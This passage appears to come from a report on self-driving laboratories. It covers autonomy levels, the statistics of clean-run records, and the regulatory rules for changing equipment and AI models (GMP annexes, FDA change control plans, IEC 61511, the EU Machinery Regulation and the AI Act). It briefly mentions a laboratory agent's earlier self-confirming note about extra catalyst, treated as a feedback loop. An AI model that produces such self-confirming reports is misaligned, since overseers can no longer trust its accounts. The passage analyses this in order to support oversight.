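Tracing and replay both need records that few laboratories keep. Zhang and colleagues, whose safety monitor the previous section described, propose a detailed way to keep them. Every reading would carry its unit, time, quality and calibration version. A ledger would record the software's proposal for each action, the safety decision, the command and the action's completion, with links to the events that led to the action. A separate manifest for each run would list the versions of the software, model and calibrations, and a missing entry would count as a reproducibility failure.

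With such links, an investigator could tell whether a bad dose came from a wrong request, a safety program that failed to block it or a pump that didn't deliver it. The plan also takes into account that device clocks drift, so the order in which messages arrive doesn't prove which event came first. A replay would check the rules alone, run on a digital twin, or run on real equipment using only operations that a person has approved.

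Most of this does not exist yet. Zhang and colleagues have built a control program that can communicate with devices and store commands, events and raw data. They have not yet validated complete replays, trained the proposed model or collected safety statistics on hardware. The existing database records when a message arrived but not the causal links, and someone with administrator rights could alter it. A finished ledger would let the laboratory find everything that depends on a faulty thermometer, but the laboratory would still need rules for what to withdraw and somebody with the authority to do so.

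### Autonomy after hundreds of clean runs

A laboratory that keeps good records could use them to decide how much supervision its software needs. *Safe-SDL* proposes six levels of autonomy, from full manual control to full independence. At level 2, the software runs experiments while a person monitors it continuously. At level 3, it works alone within a strictly defined safe operating region, with a person on standby. A system could move from level 2 to level 3 only after enough operations without an incident, "typically hundreds", to support the safety claim statistically. An incident or a broken limit would automatically return it to a lower level until people had found and corrected the cause.

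Basing autonomy on a record is better than basing it on a date, but hundreds of operations support only a modest claim. If each run has a probability *p* of an incident and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n*. For 300 runs it is about 1 per cent.

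| Runs without an incident | Highest compatible rate | Time at the dye robot's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 104 days |

The dye robot could complete 300 mixtures in about a day. At that pace, an incident rate of 1 per cent would mean nearly three incidents a day, which might be acceptable for dropped pipette tips but not for fires. A cell culture with one decision a day would need ten months to reach 300 operations, so the word "hundreds" means little unless the laboratory defines an operation and an incident.

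A laboratory can also reach 300 clean runs in a row just by continuing to try. If the true incident rate is 1 per cent and the count restarts after every incident, the system will complete its first clean series of 300 after about 1,900 runs on average, or within a week at the dye robot's pace. *Safe-SDL*'s requirement to find and correct the cause of each incident helps only if each correction lowers the rate.

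The calculation assumes that the equipment, the model and the tasks stay comparable. Three hundred runs in the first week after a calibration are poor evidence about the tenth week, when the thermometer has drifted and the seals have worn. They are also poor evidence about a new language model or a more reactive solvent. Runs that share one calibration are not fully independent, because an error in it affects all of them. Permission to work alone should therefore expire, as a calibration does, and should be reviewed whenever something it depends on changes.

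A clean record may also contain few tests of the safety equipment. If only three of the 300 runs needed the interlock and it worked each time, the highest failure rate compatible with that record is 63 per cent. The deliberate fault tests that Zhang and colleagues recommend would provide better evidence, and a laboratory can run them with harmless materials before it lets the software work alone with dangerous ones.

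## What regulated industries require when equipment or models change

A laboratory that replaces a pump or refits a model has to decide what to retest and who may approve the result. Makers of medicines, medical devices, chemicals and machinery work under rules for such changes. Most of these rules don't apply to research, but a self-driving laboratory can borrow from them.

### Qualified equipment in medicines factories

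Companies that make medicines in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), part of the official GMP guidelines, covers qualification, which means documented testing that equipment is fit for its purpose. Once the company has specified what it needs and checked the design, the testing has three main stages:

- Installation qualification checks the parts against the drawings and specifications, and includes calibrating the instruments.
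- Operational qualification checks that the equipment works as designed, including at its upper and lower limits or in the worst case.
- Performance qualification uses production materials, or substitutes that behave the same way, across the range that the process needs.

If a reactor passed these tests between 100 and 140 °C, the company must document the planned change and assess its effect before running the reactor at 145 °C. Under the annex, the company should also re-evaluate the reactor from time to time and consider "the possibility of small changes over time", so drift is a reason to test again even if nobody has altered anything.

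The annex leaves most of the method to the company. GMP-Verlag's *How to Maintain the Qualification Status of Your Equipment* (2022) lists regular calibration, maintenance, change management and periodic review as the usual ways to keep equipment qualified, and advises companies to write down how they will do each. Under the annex, three consecutive successful batches can be enough to validate a process at first, but manufacturers have to keep monitoring later batches, which provide much stronger evidence.

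The 2015 text is still in force, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is revising it, mainly to make it mandatory for manufacturers of active ingredients. EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) schedules a draft for consultation in December 2026 and publication in April 2028.

### The draft annex on artificial intelligence

*Annex 22* is a new draft GMP annex on AI that EU inspectors wrote with PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates. It covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

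The draft permits only static, deterministic models in these applications. A static model's parameters are final, so it doesn't learn during use. Deterministic means that identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Models that keep learning "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and neither should large language models. In less critical work, qualified staff may use a language model if they take responsibility for checking its outputs.

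A surrogate model could therefore meet the draft's conditions if the laboratory fitted it once and left it unchanged, but not if the software refitted it after every experiment. An agent would fail them in either case because it is a language model.

Before using a static model, the manufacturer must test it on data that was not used to develop it, and the model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Afterwards, the manufacturer must decide whether to retest whenever the model, the surrounding system or the process changes. This includes changes to the physical objects the model uses as input, such as a new kind of vial in front of a camera. If the manufacturer decides not to retest, it must fully justify that decision.

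The manufacturer also has to monitor the model's performance and check whether its inputs still fall within the tested range. The draft's example is a change in lighting, which could make an unchanged camera model less accurate.

The EU and PIC/S consulted on draft Annex 22 from July to October 2025. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the draft drew about 1,300 comments and was still not final on 4 November 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) set a target of late 2026 for the final text, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 for publication. The ban on learning models is the part most likely to change, because EMA has reopened that question.

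### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a medical device that contains AI. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application for each one. The current final guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). An earlier final version came out in December 2024.

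The plan has three parts, as Vecchione outlines in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The first describes the planned changes and has to be specific. "Improve the model" would be too vague, but "retrain the model on images from two more types of scanner" might be enough.

The second part is the method for developing, testing and introducing each change. It sets out where the new data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the model, which results count as a pass and how users will receive the update. If a new version fails the test, the manufacturer keeps the old one.

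The third part is the impact assessment, which compares the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the testing controls the risks. It also covers the combined effects of the changes, because two updates that are harmless on their own may interact.

A plan can include updates that the software installs automatically as well as those that people install, so it can allow a model to keep learning if the manufacturer can describe and test the learning in advance. A change outside the plan can still require a new application, and the FDA guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when it does (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

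### Safety functions in process plants

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Each safety function in such a system is a more formal version of the interlocks described earlier, a chain of sensor, logic and valve or switch that brings the plant to a safe state. The 2016 edition requires the operator to test the whole chain, following a written procedure. The test interval depends on the probability of failure on demand that the plant can accept, and the operator must reconsider the interval as test results and signs of wear accumulate.

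The operator must also compare how often the safety function acts with the rate assumed in the risk assessment. This check would be especially useful in a self-driving laboratory, because an optimiser can cause the interlock to act more often without anyone changing the interlock itself.

Before anyone modifies a safety function, the operator must analyse how the change could affect safety and authorise it. Afterwards, the affected functions must be retested. Setting a new trip temperature counts as a modification, even if only one number changes. The standard also separates the safety system from the ordinary control system, so that operators can update the control system without touching the last line of protection.

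### Machines whose safety functions learn

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The new regulation covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. An example would be a learned model that detects a person near a robot arm and stops the arm.

To certify such a component, the manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved for this work. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The regulation allows learning, but neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

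Someone who alters a machine after purchase can take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens if the original manufacturer didn't plan the change, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that the machine needs certain new protective measures. The change can be a software update or a new part. A planner that only chooses recipes is not a safety component if separate equipment prevents accidents.

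### Research and feedback loops in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, exempts AI systems and models developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A planner that a university builds for its own experiments should fall under this exemption. If the same system also does routine testing for customers, research is no longer its sole purpose. Building a laboratory agent on a general-purpose language model doesn't exempt the model itself, so the company that sells the model keeps its duties under the Act.

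Article 15 of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs for later operations. The Act calls these feedback loops. The agent's self-confirming note about extra catalyst worked the same way.

Article 43 is closer to the FDA's approach. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. But if the system keeps learning, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

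The Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. Most were originally due to take effect in August 2026. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), an article from a software vendor, gives the current dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.

### What binds a research laboratory

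| Rules | When they bind a laboratory |
|---|---|
| GMP and Annex 15 | When it makes medicines for patients or clinical trials |
| Draft Annex 22 | Never while it is a draft |
| FDA change control plan | Only if the laboratory develops a medical device for the US and chooses to submit a plan |
| IEC 61511 | When a regulator, a contract or the owner's own policy requires it |
| Machinery Regulation | From January 2027, if it builds machinery for its own use, unless the machinery is specially designed for research and temporary laboratory use |
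| EU AI Act | When the system serves purposes other than research; the strictest duties apply only to high-risk uses |

Some entries in the table need qualification. FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, but a manufacturer with an authorised plan has to follow that plan to avoid a new application. In the EU, GMP for veterinary medicines moved from guidance into directly applicable law on 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*. The machinery exemption may not cover a production line that a laboratory assembles from commercial robots and intends to keep for ten years.

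Workplace safety rules are the ones most certain to apply to a research laboratory. EU employers have to assess risks and adjust their precautions when circumstances change. Directive 2009/104/EC also requires them to arrange inspections of equipment that deteriorates in ways that could be dangerous, and special inspections after events such as modifications, accidents or long periods out of use. In the United States, the federal laboratory standard requires the employers it covers to have a written chemical safety plan that states which operations need prior approval, and to review the plan every year. These rules protect workers, so a laboratory can comply with them and still publish wrong results.

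### A model update in week six

In this invented case, a laboratory has been running a heated reactor for five weeks. An interlock enforces a 150 °C limit on the contents, and the planner can choose setpoints from 100 to 140 °C. The planner is a surrogate model that the team fitted before the campaign and then froze. It has mostly chosen setpoints near 120 °C. In week six, the team refits it with 300 new results, and the new version tends to choose setpoints close to 140 °C.

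If the reactor made a medicine and the model counted as critical, the draft Annex 22 would require the team to document the refit and decide whether to retest. Because the model's choices have changed so much, the team would find it hard to justify skipping the retest. The test data have to be independent, so the team sets aside 60 of the 300 results before refitting. It also decides beforehand that the average prediction error must not exceed 3 percentage points of yield.

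Suppose 50 of the 60 test results come from near 120 °C, where the average error is 2 points, and ten come from near 140 °C, where it is 7. The overall average is 2.8 points, so the model passes, although it is unreliable at the temperatures it now tends to select. Under the draft, companies should divide the conditions into subgroups where relevant, and this version would fail a separate criterion for hot runs. Annex 15 also raises the question of whether the reactor is still reliable at 140 °C. It passed its tests at that temperature before the campaign, but its thermometer has since had five weeks to drift, and the new model leaves less room for error.

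Under the FDA's approach to medical devices, the team would have written its plan before week one. The plan might permit a refit every six weeks using results from the same reactor, with the same inputs and temperature range. If the new version passed the agreed test, the team could start using it without asking for approval again. But the impact assessment would have to cover every temperature that a future version might recommend, because nobody knew in week one that the model would come to recommend 140 °C. The plan would not cover raising the maximum to 145 °C or replacing the surrogate model with an agent.

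Under IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, the team would not have to validate the planner as a safety function, because the interlock is separate. The team would have to check whether hotter runs make the interlock trip more often. If the risk assessment assumed one demand every ten years and the interlock trips twice in week six, the assumption is wrong, and the team must reconsider both the protection and the test interval. Raising the trip temperature to stop the interruptions would modify the safety function and require its own analysis, approval and test.

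The refit would probably not trigger the Machinery Regulation's rules on safety components that learn, because the model only picks temperatures. It probably would if the same update also changed how the robot arm detects people.

The AI Act's research exemption should apply. If it didn't, and the system were high-risk, it would matter whether the provider had specified this kind of refit at the first assessment. The provider would also have to address feedback loops, for example by adding randomly chosen experiments so that the training data don't come only from conditions the model selected.

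**Safety at work.** If the risk assessment assumed that the reactor would usually run at 120 °C, an employer in the EU would have to reconsider it because of the hotter runs, whatever caused them. This is the only requirement in the case that would clearly bind an ordinary research laboratory.

### Frozen models and continued learning

The main argument for freezing a model is that the version people tested is the one that runs. A model that keeps learning can learn from faulty data caused by a drifting thermometer or a worn pump, and its behaviour may change long after the test. Accidents are also harder to investigate if each of the last 500 experiments used a different version of the model.

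The argument against keeping a model fixed is that the laboratory still changes. The cell culture work at Merck and Zhang's replay of microfluidics data both showed how much updating can improve a model.

Freezing also doesn't help when people use a model in conditions its training data didn't cover. The Pharmaceutical Online column describes a consulting client whose AI tool rated the risk of quality problems. The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it didn't find familiar words such as "sterile" and rated every problem as medium or low risk. Staff approved the ratings because each one looked reasonable. Nobody noticed the error until somebody compared several months of ratings across sites. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it wasn't trained on.

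Many companies want the EU to relax its position. GMP-Verlag's *European GMP Regulations* reports that opposition to banning whole technologies was one of the main themes of the consultation, and that many respondents preferred rules based on the risk of each use. EMA held a workshop on this in summer 2026. The workshop's web page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists questions including how to validate an adaptive model and how to keep safeguards effective as the model changes. EMA also asked whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough.

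Approving changes in advance is a reasonable compromise, but it can let small losses in accuracy add up over many updates. If each new version may be up to 1 percentage point less accurate than the last, accuracy could fall by 10 points over ten updates without any of them breaking the rule. Every version should therefore meet a fixed standard set at the start of the campaign.

A bad software update can also pass a test by luck if there are enough attempts. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of passing a bad update, the chance that at least one gets through in 20 independent attempts is 64 per cent. The draft Annex 22 requires companies to record how often they have used each set of test data, which would reveal repeated attempts. A laboratory could also limit the number of attempts or collect new test data for each one.

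Neither precaution helps if the thermometer is wrong, because the training data and the test data then contain the same error. A laboratory that permits automatic updates should therefore require a recent, successful control sample before each update.

For a research laboratory, it is usually best to let the planner learn but keep the safety limits fixed. A planner that can't use its own results defeats much of the purpose of a self-driving laboratory. Within sound limits, its mistakes will mostly waste time and materials, whereas a mistaken safety limit can injure someone. The Machinery Regulation takes a similar approach, allowing a machine to learn but not to change its safety settings in a hazardous way.

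Software such as SafeOpt is the difficult case because it discovers the safe limits as it runs. The software could rule out a setting immediately, as long as the reactor can leave that setting safely, but a person would have to check the instruments behind any extension of the limits before approving it. This would slow the search, which at night would have to stay within the limits approved during the day.
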